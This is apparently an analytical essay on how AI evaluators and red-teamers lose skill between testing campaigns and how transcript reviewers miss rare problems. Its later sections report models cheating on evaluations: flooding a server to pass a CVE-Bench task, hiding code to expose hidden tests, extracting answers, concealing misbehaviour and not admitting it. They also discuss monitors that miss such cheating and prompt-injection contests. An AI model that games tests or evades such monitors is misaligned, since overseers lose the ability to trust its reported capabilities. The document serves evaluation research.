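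Finally, the experiments retest people on the task they originally learned, whereas a tester comes back to a newer model, so some of what they remember may be obsolete. 0.32 is a reasonable starting guess for the steps of a campaign that resemble a drilled procedure, such as setting up a familiar test environment. For other steps, the true figure could be higher or lower.

A team lead also can't tell from a figure in standard deviations whether someone still meets a required standard. In a study by de Ruijter and colleagues that Tatel cites, only 5% of medical students could pass a test of first aid and basic life support two years after qualifying in those skills. If most trainees only just pass at first, a moderate average loss will make most of them fail.

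### Surgeons who stop for days

In laboratory studies, researchers can control who stops practising and for how long. Hospital records cover experienced doctors whose work has real consequences, but their breaks aren't random, and the patients they treat on their return may not be typical.

Hockenberry and Helmchen (2014), in *The Nature of Surgeon Human Capital Depreciation*, studied 56,315 coronary bypass operations by 188 surgeons in Pennsylvania between 2006 and 2010. They tested whether patients were more likely to die when more days had passed since the surgeon's last inpatient procedure of any kind. They controlled for fixed differences between surgeons and between hospitals, so in effect they compared each surgeon after a longer break with the same surgeon after a shorter one.

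On average, 2.72% of patients died in hospital. Each extra day away raised that rate by about 0.067 percentage points, a relative increase of 2.4%. It also raised the rate of death within a day of the operation by nearly 0.05 points, which is a larger relative increase (7.4%) because such deaths are rarer.

Surgeons returning from a break might first choose easy patients, which would hide the effect of time away, or the sickest people on the waiting list, which would exaggerate it. Hockenberry and Helmchen therefore looked separately at emergency patients. Surgeons have little choice about which of these patients they treat, because hospitals fix the on-call rota in advance. In this group, each extra day away raised the in-hospital death rate by 0.20 percentage points, a relative increase of 5.0%. Among the 9,853 emergency patients of the 93 surgeons who did at least 100 bypasses a year,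 the increase was 0.398 percentage points, or 11.4%. A surgeon's time away was also not clearly related to how many other illnesses patients had or whether they had come in with a heart attack. Selection of patients therefore seems unlikely to explain the result, although hospital records aren't enough to rule it out.

The effect is larger among busy surgeons, despite their heavy practice. Hockenberry and Helmchen suggest that busy surgeons may take harder cases, where a lapse is more likely to kill the patient.

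They also tried to work out what was going wrong. Let *p* be the chance of a life-threatening complication, *r* the share of complications that the surgeon spots and treats successfully, and *c* the cost of treating one. Then

risk of death = *p*(1 − *r*)

cost = *a* + *p* × *r* × *c*

where *a* is the basic cost of the operation. If a break makes surgeons clumsier, *c* goes up: treatment costs more, but patients don't die more often. If it makes them less observant, *r* goes down, so more patients die and costs fall, because nobody pays to treat a complication that nobody noticed. To take an invented value, if *p* were 10%, the average death rate would mean that surgeons rescued 72.8% of patients with complications, and one more day away would lower that to 72.1%.

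Costs did fall, by about 0.6% for each extra day, even after accounting for patient deaths. This supports the idea that surgeons were missing things, but only indirectly, because no one watched the operations. AI testing could fail in the same way. A tester who misses a warning sign in a transcript saves the time of investigating it, which makes the campaign look efficient.

The effect was weaker when Hockenberry and Helmchen counted days since the last bypass instead of days since any procedure, and in the full sample it was no longer statistically significant. Other operations apparently helped maintain the surgeons' skill. KC and Staats found that surgeons improve more from experience with the same procedure than from related experience, so the practice that builds a skill may differ from the practice that maintains it for a few days. This gives testers some reason to hope that smaller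 hands-on work between campaigns will help maintain their skills.

These results don't directly show the effect of a four-month gap, because the surgeons' average break was two days and most had operated within the past week. Multiplying the daily effect by 120 would add 8 percentage points to the death rate for all patients and 48 for the busy surgeons' emergency patients, which is not believable, so the effect must level off. An earlier study in Taiwan by Hockenberry, Lien and Chou also suggests this. Compared with a break of up to two days, a break of 3 to 14 days raised bypass deaths by 11% to 14%, and a longer one by 22%. The Pennsylvania study may have detected something closer to a loss of sharpness than to forgetting how to operate.

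### Doctors who stop for months

Fitzgerald and colleagues studied much longer breaks, following American military doctors who went on combat deployments and then returned to ordinary practice. *Military Surgeon Outcomes Post-Deployment* (2026), a summary by Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, reports that the data covered 690 surgeons and 486 obstetricians between 2007 and 2017, and that the break typically lasted about six months.

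In the first two months after a surgeon came back, the chance that a patient would have to return to hospital within 90 days rose by about six percentage points, or 48%, which implies a rise from roughly 12.5% to 18.5%. The rate then fell, and within six months it was statistically indistinguishable from its earlier level.

Obstetricians took longer to recover. Their rate of caesarean sections rose by about 74% and stayed high for up to nine months. Records from before delivery showed no increase in the mothers' likelihood of needing a caesarean. Fitzgerald and colleagues infer a deeper change in clinical judgement.

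The armed forces decide which doctors deploy, and Fitzgerald and colleagues describe the assignment as close to random. If it is, the doctors who went were on average no worse or more tired beforehand than those who stayed, and the later rise in readmissions is an effect of deployment. A civilian doctor's six months off is harder to interpret, because doctors who choose to stop may differ from those who don't, and the reason for the break, such as illness, exhaustion or caring for a baby, could itself affect later work.

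Lack of practice may not have caused doctors' worse results after deployment. Deployment also brings danger, poor sleep and separation from family. Doctors treat different patients while they are away, and come home to colleagues and equipment that may have changed. Their recovery over several months could reflect regained skill, but recovery from stress would explain it almost as well. Better results after more recent practice favour the skill explanation. Doubling recent volume lowered caesarean rates by 11% and also lowered readmissions among surgeons' patients.

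Loss of confidence is another possible explanation, especially for the obstetricians. In *Self-Reported Changes in Comfort Level With Basic OB/GYN Procedures After Deployment* (2016), 66 physicians reported being less comfortable with nearly every procedure they were asked about. An obstetrician who no longer trusts herself to manage a difficult labour may operate sooner. But low confidence may result from lack of practice. Braun and colleagues, whom Tatel cites, found that doctors back from deployment were less confident about procedures they had rarely encountered while away.

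Penn LDI also cautions that some deployed doctors keep providing care, so the break isn't always complete. It adds that military patients tend to be younger than civilian ones and that the study grouped surgeons from different specialties together. Even so, the study is the best field evidence on gaps as long as those AI testers might have, and it shows that returning professionals can do measurably worse for months.

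### Overlearning and relearning

Continuing to practise a task after first getting it right, which psychologists call overlearning, reduces forgetting. Accuracy often stops improving while the trainee is still becoming faster and doing the task more automatically. A trainer who stops at the first perfect score will therefore overestimate how well the trainee has learned.

A meta-analysis by Driskell and colleagues estimated that overlearning improves retention by 0.63 standard deviations. Arthur and colleagues cite an experiment in which soldiers who had overlearned how to take apart and reassemble a machine gun forgot less of the procedure. Their own meta-analysis found little evidence of a benefit, but 87% of the studies did not report enough to judge how much overlearning had taken place. Tatel doubts that overlearning explains much outside simple tasks, because few people practise a complex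 skill until it becomes automatic. An AI tester could overlearn the routine for checking that a test environment is sealed off from the internet, but it is harder to see how anyone could overlearn inventing new attacks.

For everything else, much depends on how fast the skill comes back. The surgeons' patients fared worst in the first two months after the surgeons returned, and the invented team's campaigns last only one month. If testers recovered at the same pace, they would finish each campaign before they had regained their skill, then stop again for four months.

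Calendar time is probably the wrong measure, however, since people relearn by doing the task. A red-teamer may try several hundred attacks in the first week of a campaign and quickly recover their skill at attacking, provided the results show which attempts came close. But the same person may judge the severity of only two or three serious findings in the whole campaign and write one report, so they may be almost as rusty at those tasks at the end as at the start.

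## Judgement about rare findings

A person can stay good at carrying out a test while getting worse at judging its result. In CVE-Bench, a set of cybersecurity tasks, a model has to exploit a particular known vulnerability in a server. In one task the intended exploit sends the server into an endless loop, and the scoring software checks only whether the server has stopped responding. CAISI found that OpenAI's GPT-4o had passed this task by flooding the server with random data. Flooding a server doesn't require the vulnerability, so the pass was no evidence that the model could exploit it.

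A tester might run this task after eight months on other work. She follows her checklist to set up the server, launch the model and record the pass. A year earlier she would have wondered why a hard exploit took a single command, and she would have opened the transcript. Now it doesn't occur to her, and her report overstates what the model can do. A colleague who checked her procedure would find nothing wrong, because she followed every step correctly. Judgement may also return more slowly than technique. Fitzgerald and colleagues inferred this from the obstetricians' long recovery after deployment.

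### When an expert's hunch deserves trust

*Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) is the standard account of when to trust professional intuition. The two psychologists came from opposing camps. Gary Klein had studied fire commanders who sense that a building is about to collapse, while Daniel Kahneman had studied confident professionals who turn out to be wrong. They treat intuition as recognition, in which something in the situation calls up a pattern stored in memory, and conclude that it deserves trust under two conditions. The environment must be regular enough for cues to be reliably linked to outcomes, and the person must have had an adequate chance to learn those cues through practice and good feedback, preferably soon after the judgement.

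Some nurses in neonatal intensive care can spot a dangerous infection before the blood test is positive. They can learn to do this because sick infants show early signs, and the nurses see many infants and soon find out which were ill. Experts who make long-range political forecasts do no better than untrained newspaper readers, because the events are too irregular for anyone to learn to predict. Firefighters facing a skyscraper with unexpected damage to its heat shielding have a different problem, because they have never had the chance to learn how such a building behaves.

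A person can meet the conditions for expertise in one part of a job and not in another. Kahneman and Klein call this "fractionated expertise" and think it is the rule. Auditors who are expert with accounts receivable may be much worse with signs of fraud, and weather forecasters predict rain better than hail. An AI evaluator might likewise be excellent at telling whether an agent finished its task but poor at telling whether an odd remark in its reasoning matters.

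Evaluators also can't rely on how sure they feel. As a young officer in the Israeli army, Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training and felt certain he could predict how they would do. The officer school's results showed that his assessments had almost no predictive value, but he still felt certain.

In *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments*, Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer (2015) distinguish kind environments, where feedback is plentiful and accurate, from wicked ones, where it is missing or misleading. Their example is a New York physician of the early twentieth century who was famous for diagnosing typhoid early by feeling patients' tongues. His diagnoses always proved right because he was carrying the disease from one patient to the next on his hands.

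An evaluator works in both kinds of environment, sometimes within an hour:

| Judgement | Are there reliable cues? | Does the tester learn the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Did this jailbreak work? | Usually, in the model's reply | Within seconds |
| Did the model cheat to pass the test? | Often, in the transcript | Only if someone looks |
| Does this odd remark reveal a dangerous disposition? | Unknown, and the cues may change with the next model | Rarely, perhaps never |
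| How much harm would this flaw do in use? | Some | Seldom, if the developer repairs it first |

Dismissed warning signs fit one of the wicked cases that Hogarth and colleagues describe, in which the learner never sees part of the data. In their example, a personnel manager never finds out how rejected candidates would have performed. Suppose a reviewer receives 100 odd-looking transcripts, 20 of which contain real problems. She investigates 40 and finds real problems in 15, then dismisses the other 60, including five with real problems. She discovers that 25 of her investigations led nowhere but never hears about the five problems she missed, so if she learns from this experience, she will investigate less next time.

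The cues can also change meaning. METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and noted that the model sometimes cheated and concealed misbehaviour. METR found it somewhat reassuring that OpenAI had caught and reported such open misbehaviour, because that suggested OpenAI would catch worse. METR says it could become more worried if future models misbehave much less, since they may have learned to evade detection. A clean transcript could then come from a well-behaved model or from one that hides its misbehaviour, and evaluators could not learn to tell the two apart by reading clean transcripts, however many they read.

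### Why people miss what they seldom see

Even with reliable cues, people tend to overlook things that rarely turn up. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked people to look for tools among overlapping objects in pictures that resembled X-rays of luggage. People missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16% when one picture in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. People who seldom found anything also gave up searching sooner.

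Fleck and Mitroff (2007) suggested in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* that people miss rare targets more often because repeatedly answering "no" gets them into a rhythm, and they press the key too early. When people could correct their last answer, most of the extra misses disappeared. But Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe (2009) found that people searching more complicated, luggage-like pictures still missed many rare targets when they could correct themselves.

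In *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks* (2007), Wolfe and colleagues traced these errors to people demanding more evidence before saying "yes" when targets were rare. Their ability to distinguish a target from clutter had not changed. Several attempts to get people to demand less evidence failed, but occasional short bursts of retraining worked. During retraining, targets were common and people got full feedback on every answer. They then kept a better threshold when targets were rare and they got no feedback. An AI team could try something similar by planting known flaws among its transcripts.

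### A threshold that moves

A hypothetical example shows why the threshold moves. A reviewer mentally gives each transcript a suspicion score and flags every transcript that scores above a threshold *t*. The scores for harmless and harmful transcripts each follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, but harmless transcripts average 0 and harmful ones average 2.

Let *p* be the share of transcripts that are harmful, and let a miss be *k* times as bad as a false alarm. A harmful transcript is *e*^(2*t* − 2) times as likely as a harmless one to score exactly *t*. She should flag it if that ratio, multiplied by the odds *p*/(1 − *p*) and by *k*, is more than 1. The best threshold is therefore

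*t* = 1 + ½ ln[(1 − *p*) / (*k* × *p*)]

If she treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad, so that *k* = 1, she gets these results:

| Share harmful | Best threshold | Harmful transcripts missed | Harmless transcripts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.0 | 16% | 16% |
| 10% | 2.1 | 54% | 1.8% |
| 1% | 3.3 | 90% | 0.05% |

In a batch of 1,000 transcripts with ten harmful ones, raising the threshold from 1.0 to 3.3 cuts her mistakes from about 159 to about 10, but she now misses nine of the ten harmful transcripts. Counting only mistakes would make this look like a large improvement. Her ability to tell harmful and harmless transcripts apart has not changed, since their averages are still two points apart.

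If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the formula gives a threshold of 1.0 again, even when only 1% of transcripts are harmful. So a team has to decide how bad a miss is before it can say whether a reviewer is too cautious or too lax. A reviewer who relies on her own experience will probably set *k* too low, because she loses an afternoon to each false alarm but may never hear about a miss.

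### What radiologists add

Even experts miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal breast cancer screening, where cancer is rare, over nine months. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a session where half the cases had cancer, and they missed 12%.

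Gur and colleagues (2003), in *Prevalence effect in a laboratory environment*, found no significant effect on accuracy when they varied the share of abnormal chest images from 2% to 28%. The two results may be compatible. Gur and colleagues measured accuracy across all possible thresholds, and that measure wouldn't change if a reader only became more reluctant to say "yes".

Reading volume matters too, though the evidence is mixed. American rules require a radiologist to read at least 960 mammograms every two years, while readers in British screening are expected to read 5,000 a year. If about five in every 1,000 women screened have cancer, a radiologist reading the American minimum sees about 2.4 cancers a year, compared with about 25 for a British reader who reads 5,000.

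Esserman and colleagues (2002), in *Improving the accuracy of mammography*, gave British and American radiologists the same set of films and compared how many cancers each group found when it correctly cleared 90% of the healthy women. American radiologists who read a low volume of mammograms found 65% of the cancers, those with a medium volume 70%, those with a high volume 76%, and the British 79%. However, Beam, Conant and Sickles (2003) tested 110 American radiologists and found no clear link between recent reading volume and accuracy after adjusting for other factors.

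In a study of actual screening, Buist and colleagues (2011) found that busier radiologists raised fewer false alarms and detected about the same share of cancers. If they had only raised their threshold for an alarm, they would have missed more cancers, so they seem to have been better at telling cancer from harmless tissue. As with surgeons, they may have been better to begin with.

Radiologists also get feedback that AI evaluators lack. A cancer that a radiologist misses usually grows until someone finds it, and screening programmes can then re-examine the old films. A model's flaw may never become apparent, or it may disappear when the developer retires the model.

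### Reading transcripts for cheating

A transcript reviewer looks for rare targets in far more material. The UK AI Security Institute's 2025 case study, *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, covers 6,390 transcripts from the institute's tests, and many such transcripts run to dozens of pages. At 30 pages each and two minutes a page, one person would need 6,390 hours to read them all, or nearly four working years. Two testers on a month-long campaign have about 300 hours between them for all their work.

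How much this matters depends on what they are looking for. The institute's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) reports that every model it checked for cheating tried to cheat at least sometimes in its cyber tests. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives rates from 7.8% of runs for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 (67 of 475). Successful cheating is rarer. Maia Hamin and Benjamin Edelman (2025), writing for CAISI, report that models solved tasks by cheating in 4.8% of logs on CAISI's version of CVE-Bench and 0.3% on Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag puzzles, where they looked up the answers online. Both figures are lower bounds. The break-ins by Claude were rarer still, at about one run in 23,500.

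Suppose a reviewer picks 500 runs at random from a very large set and reads them perfectly:

| What the reviewer is looking for | Share of runs | Chance of at least one in 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Attempted cheating by GPT-5.4 | 14.1% | Almost certain |
| Successful cheating on CVE-Bench | 4.8% | Almost certain |
| Successful cheating on Cybench | 0.3% | 78% |
| A break-in at a real organisation | 1 in 23,500 | 2% |

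If the reviewer misses 30% of cases, as people did at the lowest frequency in the luggage experiment, the 78% falls to 65%. The 30% is only a guess, because reading differs from scanning a picture and nobody appears to have measured the low-prevalence effect in people reading transcripts. For the rarest events, the sample is the bigger problem, since even a perfect reader would probably never see one.

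The British and American bodies therefore used language models to search for cheating. AISI had a model read the full reasoning and actions in each run and flag runs that broke the task's rules or went outside its scope. Staff revised this monitor several times to reduce false alarms and checked it against cheating that people had already found manually. They still treat the resulting rates as lower bounds. AISI also manually reviews transcripts for its published capability results. It says that, to the best of its knowledge, no model has achieved a reported score through undetected cheating, though reviewers may have missed some cases.

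Asking the models whether they had cheated was not enough, because they didn't reliably admit it. They described cheating as wrong less than half the time. They often cheated without mentioning it in their written reasoning, and some considered whether an action would be cheating and then did it anyway.

CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes a search of its old logs with a panel of three models. Each model rated its confidence that a run contained cheating from 1 to 10, and CAISI reported cases where the average was 5 or more. This cutoff is a decision threshold like the invented reviewer's. Ratings of 9, 3 and 3 would meet the threshold, but 9, 3 and 2 would not, although one model was nearly certain in both cases.

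People then checked every successful case that CAISI reported. According to *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, CAISI deliberately began developing the tool with "overzealous" reviewers that flagged, for example, any internet search or any solution that differed from the intended one. Staff could remove false alarms later, but a reviewer that flagged too little might have hidden a whole type of cheating from them. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* took more care to avoid false alarms, at least for the cases it would call severe. Both choices are reasonable, because false alarms do less harm in a search for unknown kinds of misconduct than in a published rate of severe misconduct.

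### One set of runs, three results

After finding cheating, reviewers have to decide what it means for the result. METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would take on tasks that the model completes half the time. METR detected cheating at a higher rate in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same standard scaffold. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that would reveal the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that stated the expected answer.

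| How METR treats the cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discards those runs | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not stated |

All three figures come from the same runs, yet the highest is at least 24 times the lowest. Each way of scoring the cheating has a flaw. Counting it as failure can understate a model's ability, because a model that cheats may also have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting it as success gives credit for the wrong skill, because stealing an answer from the test software doesn't show that the model can write the program. Discarding the runs left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

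METR regards none of the three as a robust measurement. It relied instead on scores OpenAI had supplied from other benchmarks and on the long-term trend in AI progress, and concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks. A team that could run the tests but not make that kind of judgement might have published 11.3 hours because its usual method produced it.

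### Agreement and second readers

Reviewers can disagree because they are using different definitions. AISI counts an action as cheating if it is out of scope or the rules forbid it. CAISI's *AI models can cheat on evaluations?* defines cheating as getting round what the evaluator meant to measure, regardless of what the rules said or what the model understood. CAISI had once told models on CVE-Bench not to look up "any additional information" about a vulnerability, though its staff thought it reasonable to download the software's source code. A reviewer who read that rule strictly would have called the download cheating. After CAISI rewrote its rules, its review tool raised fewer false alarms.

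Severity is harder to define. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* calls misbehaviour severe if it is flagrant (blatant and persistent, or with evidence of malicious intent) or has significant consequences, such as damage that is difficult to reverse. Two careful people could still disagree about what counts as "persistent" or "significant". In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli and colleagues (2022) had several people rate the same attacks on Anthropic's models and found that they often disagreed about whether an attack had succeeded, which should be easier to judge than its severity.

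The usual way of reporting agreement can hide this when findings are rare. Suppose two reviewers read the same 100 transcripts. Each flags two as severe, and only one transcript is on both lists. They agree on 98 of the 100, which sounds excellent. But two people who each flagged 2% at random would agree on about 96% by chance. Cohen's kappa, a measure that corrects for this, is

(0.98 − 0.9608) / (1 − 0.9608) ≈ 0.49

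where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give. So the reviewers agree on almost everything except the severe cases, which are the ones that matter.

Kahneman and Klein note that experts also often reach different conclusions when they see the same case twice. They describe a study of 29 clinicians who judged from personality tests whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. A simple statistical model of each clinician's judgements was almost always more accurate than the clinician, apparently because it applied that person's rules consistently. Written criteria for severity may likewise help evaluators by making their judgements more consistent, at least for kinds of misbehaviour they have seen before.

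Double reading is a partial remedy. Two people judge each case independently, and a third settles their disagreements. Taylor and Potts (2008) reviewed studies of breast screening and found that double reading with arbitration detected more cancers than single reading and called back fewer women. For AI evaluators, the gain depends on whether the two readers miss different problems. If each misses 30% of problems independently, both will miss only 9%. But if half of each reader's misses are problems that nobody on the team would recognise, the pair will still miss about 18%. Two people who trained together and share the same idea of what cheating looks like may well be closer to 18%.

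A full second reading takes a small team considerable time. The invented team spends 12 person-months a year on campaigns. If a quarter of that goes on reading transcripts, reading them all again adds three person-months, or 5% of its five people's total working time for the year. The second reader could be someone who isn't on the campaign, who would then get some practice in judgement between their own campaigns.

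The second person can save time by reading everything the first one flagged and a random sample of the rest. Only the sample can turn up warning signs that the first reader dismissed, but a small sample can't rule out rare problems. If the second reader checks 300 unflagged transcripts, misses nothing and finds no problems, the team can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of the unflagged transcripts contain one. In a campaign of 10,000 runs, nearly 100 transcripts could still contain problems.

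## Whether the evidence from medicine carries over to AI red-teaming

A surgeon who comes back after four months finds that human anatomy hasn't changed. An AI tester who has been away that long may come back to a model with different abilities and different weaknesses. To see how far figures from operating theatres apply to AI testers, it helps to write the analogy out as an argument:

1. What a campaign finds depends on the testers' skill, and testers differ in skill.
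2. That skill grows with practice.
3. It fades when practice stops.
4. What a tester learned on one model still helps on the next.

If all four are true, a team that tests rarely will miss problems it would have found with more practice. If skill hardly matters, it makes little difference who runs the tests. If nothing carries over from one model to the next, extra practice on today's models won't help next year, however well the testers remember what they learned.

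### Whether some testers find more than others

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) listed as an open question what skills people need to undermine AI systems and how those skills are distributed. Public contests have since partly answered it. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes one in which 464 people tried to make AI agents do something harmful without the user noticing. Of their 271,588 attempts on 13 models, 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. A few participants had a disproportionate influence on the results, which the researchers attributed to skill.

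Effort could produce the same pattern. If everyone succeeded 3.2% of the time, someone who made 5,000 attempts would have about 160 successes and someone who made 100 would have three. Dziemian and colleagues provide better evidence from a search for near-identical attacks that worked in several scenarios. They found five families of these attacks, and four of the families were each the work of a different person. The largest family worked on nine models and in 21 of the 41 scenarios. Persistence alone seems unlikely to produce that, although someone might have found an attack by luck and then reused it.

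Differences between people show up mostly on hard tasks. Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess (2025), in *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls*, analysed a ten-day AI red-teaming contest with 217 active players. About 98% of them solved the introductory task and about 34% the final one. If the organisers had set only the introductory task, nearly all the players would have looked equally skilled. Some of those who didn't finish may have run out of time or interest, so the 34% doesn't measure only skill.

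Another contest is more informative about elicitation. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (Tang, Janis and colleagues, 2026) studied 41 of the 95 participants in a 24-hour university event with 17 security puzzles. The participants were trying to get useful work out of an AI assistant, not attack it, and this is close to what an evaluator does when eliciting a model's abilities.

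People who reported high expertise in both security and AI generally scored highest. Of those who reported knowing little about security but a lot about using AI, 64% still reached intermediate or high scores. Of those who reported neither kind of expertise, 85% solved one puzzle or none. Only three people had at least intermediate security expertise but little experience of AI, and two of them also solved one puzzle or none. When Tang and colleagues went through the chat logs task by task, they found that users with high AI expertise succeeded in 62% of their tasks and users with low AI expertise in 27%, although everyone had access to the same models.

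Differences between testers probably affect results, at least when the target is difficult, but they may hardly matter on a weakly defended model.

### Whether practice makes the difference

Tang and colleagues measured AI expertise by asking people how many security challenges they had solved with AI. They classed people who had solved up to five as novices and people who had solved more than ten as experts. If two students each tried 20 challenges, and one solved 12 and the other four, the first would count as an expert and the second as a novice, despite equal practice. The measure therefore partly reflects who was already good, much as selective referral gives good surgeons more cases. Even honest self-reports of this kind can't show that practice improved anyone.

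Attendance at earlier contests is a cleaner measure, because people can attend without solving anything. It made no visible difference to scores. Eight of the ten highest scorers had been to two or fewer earlier contests, and four were at their first, but first-timers were about as common among all participants (17 of 41, or 41%). Ten people are too few to rule out a moderate effect, though, and a student can practise in courses or at work without entering contests.

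In the contest with 464 participants, the share of attempts that succeeded stayed roughly constant throughout. This doesn't rule out individual improvement, because the researchers pooled everyone's attempts and didn't follow individuals. Suppose everyone succeeds 3% of the time at first. If half the later attempts come from people who have improved to 4.5%, and half from newcomers who succeed 1.5% of the time, the overall rate is still 3%.

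The curves for several models did rise more steeply for a while. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that participants had found something effective and were reusing it. If that is right, some learning in red-teaming comes in jumps when somebody finds a method that works, and their colleagues can copy it without the practice that led to it. Surgeons can also copy a technique, but they still need physical practice to perform it.

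Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 people in China who did red-teaming or related work, and their accounts suggest several ways of learning. One interviewee starts each working day by looking up the latest AI technology and possible threats. Another found a better way to prepare test material, and the whole team adopted it.

Others bring their methods from an earlier field. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 people who build or reuse collections of test prompts, 15 of them PhD students. Twenty saw red-teaming as a search for inputs that make a model fail, and judged their work by its coverage and success rate. The other two came from natural language processing. They treated red-teaming as detecting unacceptable text and scored their results against labels fixed in advance. The two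 groups could run the same number of campaigns and develop different skills.

Both sets of interviews show how little experience people in the field have. More than half of the practitioners in China had done red-teaming for less than a year, and nobody had done it for more than four. In the other study, six people had about two years' experience, seven had one year, and many had only a few months. Researchers can compare novice surgeons with surgeons who have practised for ten years, but they would struggle to find red-teamers with that much experience. Neither set of interviews measured performance, so they can't show how much anyone improved.

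The number of cases a red-teamer handles may also be a poor measure of practice. One red-teamer at a social media company monitored a fixed set of keywords, and his team's discussions didn't go beyond the assigned lists. An outside expert on a government project wrote prompts to test whether the system would reproduce terms from a list of four to five thousand banned ones. Someone could run thousands of such prompts in a year and learn little about finding new kinds of failure.

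Heart surgeons' results at a hospital improved with the number of operations they had recently done there, but practice in one place can narrow a red-teamer's thinking. A researcher told Ren and colleagues that red-teamers who know how their colleagues trained a model tend to look for faults from that angle, and so try attacks the developers have already defended against. If this researcher is right, familiarity with the developers could make a red-teamer less effective, because finding flaws depends partly on thinking differently from them.

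It is plausible that AI testers become more skilled with practice, but there is little direct evidence of this. The idea is most plausible for elicitation, where people who had worked more with AI also used it differently.

### Instructions as a rival explanation

Testers might also find different things because different people briefed them. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, reviewed 228 exercises and methods, 38 manual and 190 automated. The instructions ranged from a single sentence to more than 500 words. Some described categories of harm in detail, while others never explained what would count as harmful.

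They then ran an experiment that varied only the instructions. They took five sets of instructions that organisations had written for human red-teamers and had a language model rewrite each set for three kinds of harm at three levels of detail, producing 45 versions. For each version, one attacking model wrote 100 attacks and refined them against five target models. This made 22,500 attacks (45 × 100 × 5), of which 20,812 gave usable results.

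| Feature of the instructions | Share of attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Worked examples | 21.7% with, 14.4% without |
| Definitions of harm | 15.1% with, 18.7% without |
| Length | 18.0% short, 14.9% medium, 19.2% long |
| Detail about the harm | 18.3% low, 16.1% medium, 17.3% high |

Instructions with worked examples were associated with 50% more successful attacks than instructions without them. Feffer and colleagues caution that some other difference between the five original texts could be responsible, because they didn't vary the use of examples within each text. The effect of the level of detail is smaller but more certain, because they varied it deliberately. The measured features of the instructions accounted for only about 6% of the variation in whether an attack succeeded. Adding the kind of harm, the original text and the target model raised this to about 10%.

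The attackers in this experiment were models, not people. Language models are sensitive to wording, whereas an experienced person might ignore a poor brief or ask what it meant. The experiment also held the attacker's expertise fixed, so it can't show whether instructions matter more than skill. When Feffer and colleagues repeated it with a more capable attacking model, the instructions had similar effects but more attacks succeeded overall, which hints that both matter. The researchers don't regard their simulations as a substitute for studies of people.

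Even so, a team lead should take the rival explanation seriously. Suppose a tester succeeds in 14% of attempts in spring and 22% in autumn, and the lead added examples to the brief over the summer. The new brief, rather than practice, could explain the whole improvement. Managers can also distort results more directly. One tester in China recalled his boss hinting, on the fifth day of an exercise, that the red team should let the defenders win. A count of that team's findings would be a poor measure of its skill.

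The effect of instructions is also useful, because a written brief keeps what testers may forget between campaigns. An experienced tester who puts good examples into the instructions passes on some of what they know to whoever runs the next campaign. But writing those examples takes skill, and they can go out of date.

### Whether testers forget

The contests can't show whether testers' skill fades, because neither study retested participants months later. The university event lasted a day, and the contest with 464 participants lasted three weeks.

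Even so, AI testers probably lose some skill when they don't practise, as people do in tasks as different as typing, first aid and heart surgery. How much they lose is an open question. The estimate of 0.32 standard deviations for a four-month gap may not apply to them, because it came from skills that end in a physical action.

Programmers and security testers resemble AI red-teamers more than surgeons do. They work at a keyboard on systems that change, and much of their skill is forming and testing ideas about how a system will respond. A measurement of how much they forget would be a better starting point than one from surgery, but it could still be too low for red-teamers. Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025), in *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, point out that people write ordinary source code for other people to read, whereas testers know an AI model mostly from its inputs and outputs.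 A programmer who has forgotten how a program works can usually reread the code, but a tester who has forgotten how a model behaves has to experiment again or rely on a colleague's notes.

Repeated contests could directly test whether red-teamers who practise rarely lose their skill or whether their knowledge goes out of date. Dziemian and colleagues plan to hold theirs regularly, with quarterly updates. The organisers could include one openly released model, unchanged, in every round and track each participant across rounds. If people who skipped two rounds did worse on that model than they had before, they had probably forgotten something. If they did about as well on it but fell behind regular participants on the new models, their knowledge had gone out of date. The comparison wouldn't be perfect, because people who skip rounds may differ from those who don't.

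### Coming back to a different model

Skills can become obsolete without decaying. A hypothetical cyber specialist finishes a campaign in January and returns in July having forgotten nothing, but the developer has since replaced the model. She remembers that the old model either solved a task within an hour or never did, so she stops each run after an hour. The new model works more slowly and checks its own results, and it solves many tasks in the second hour. Her report therefore understates the new model's ability. Drilling her on the January procedure would have made her more certain of the wrong time limit.

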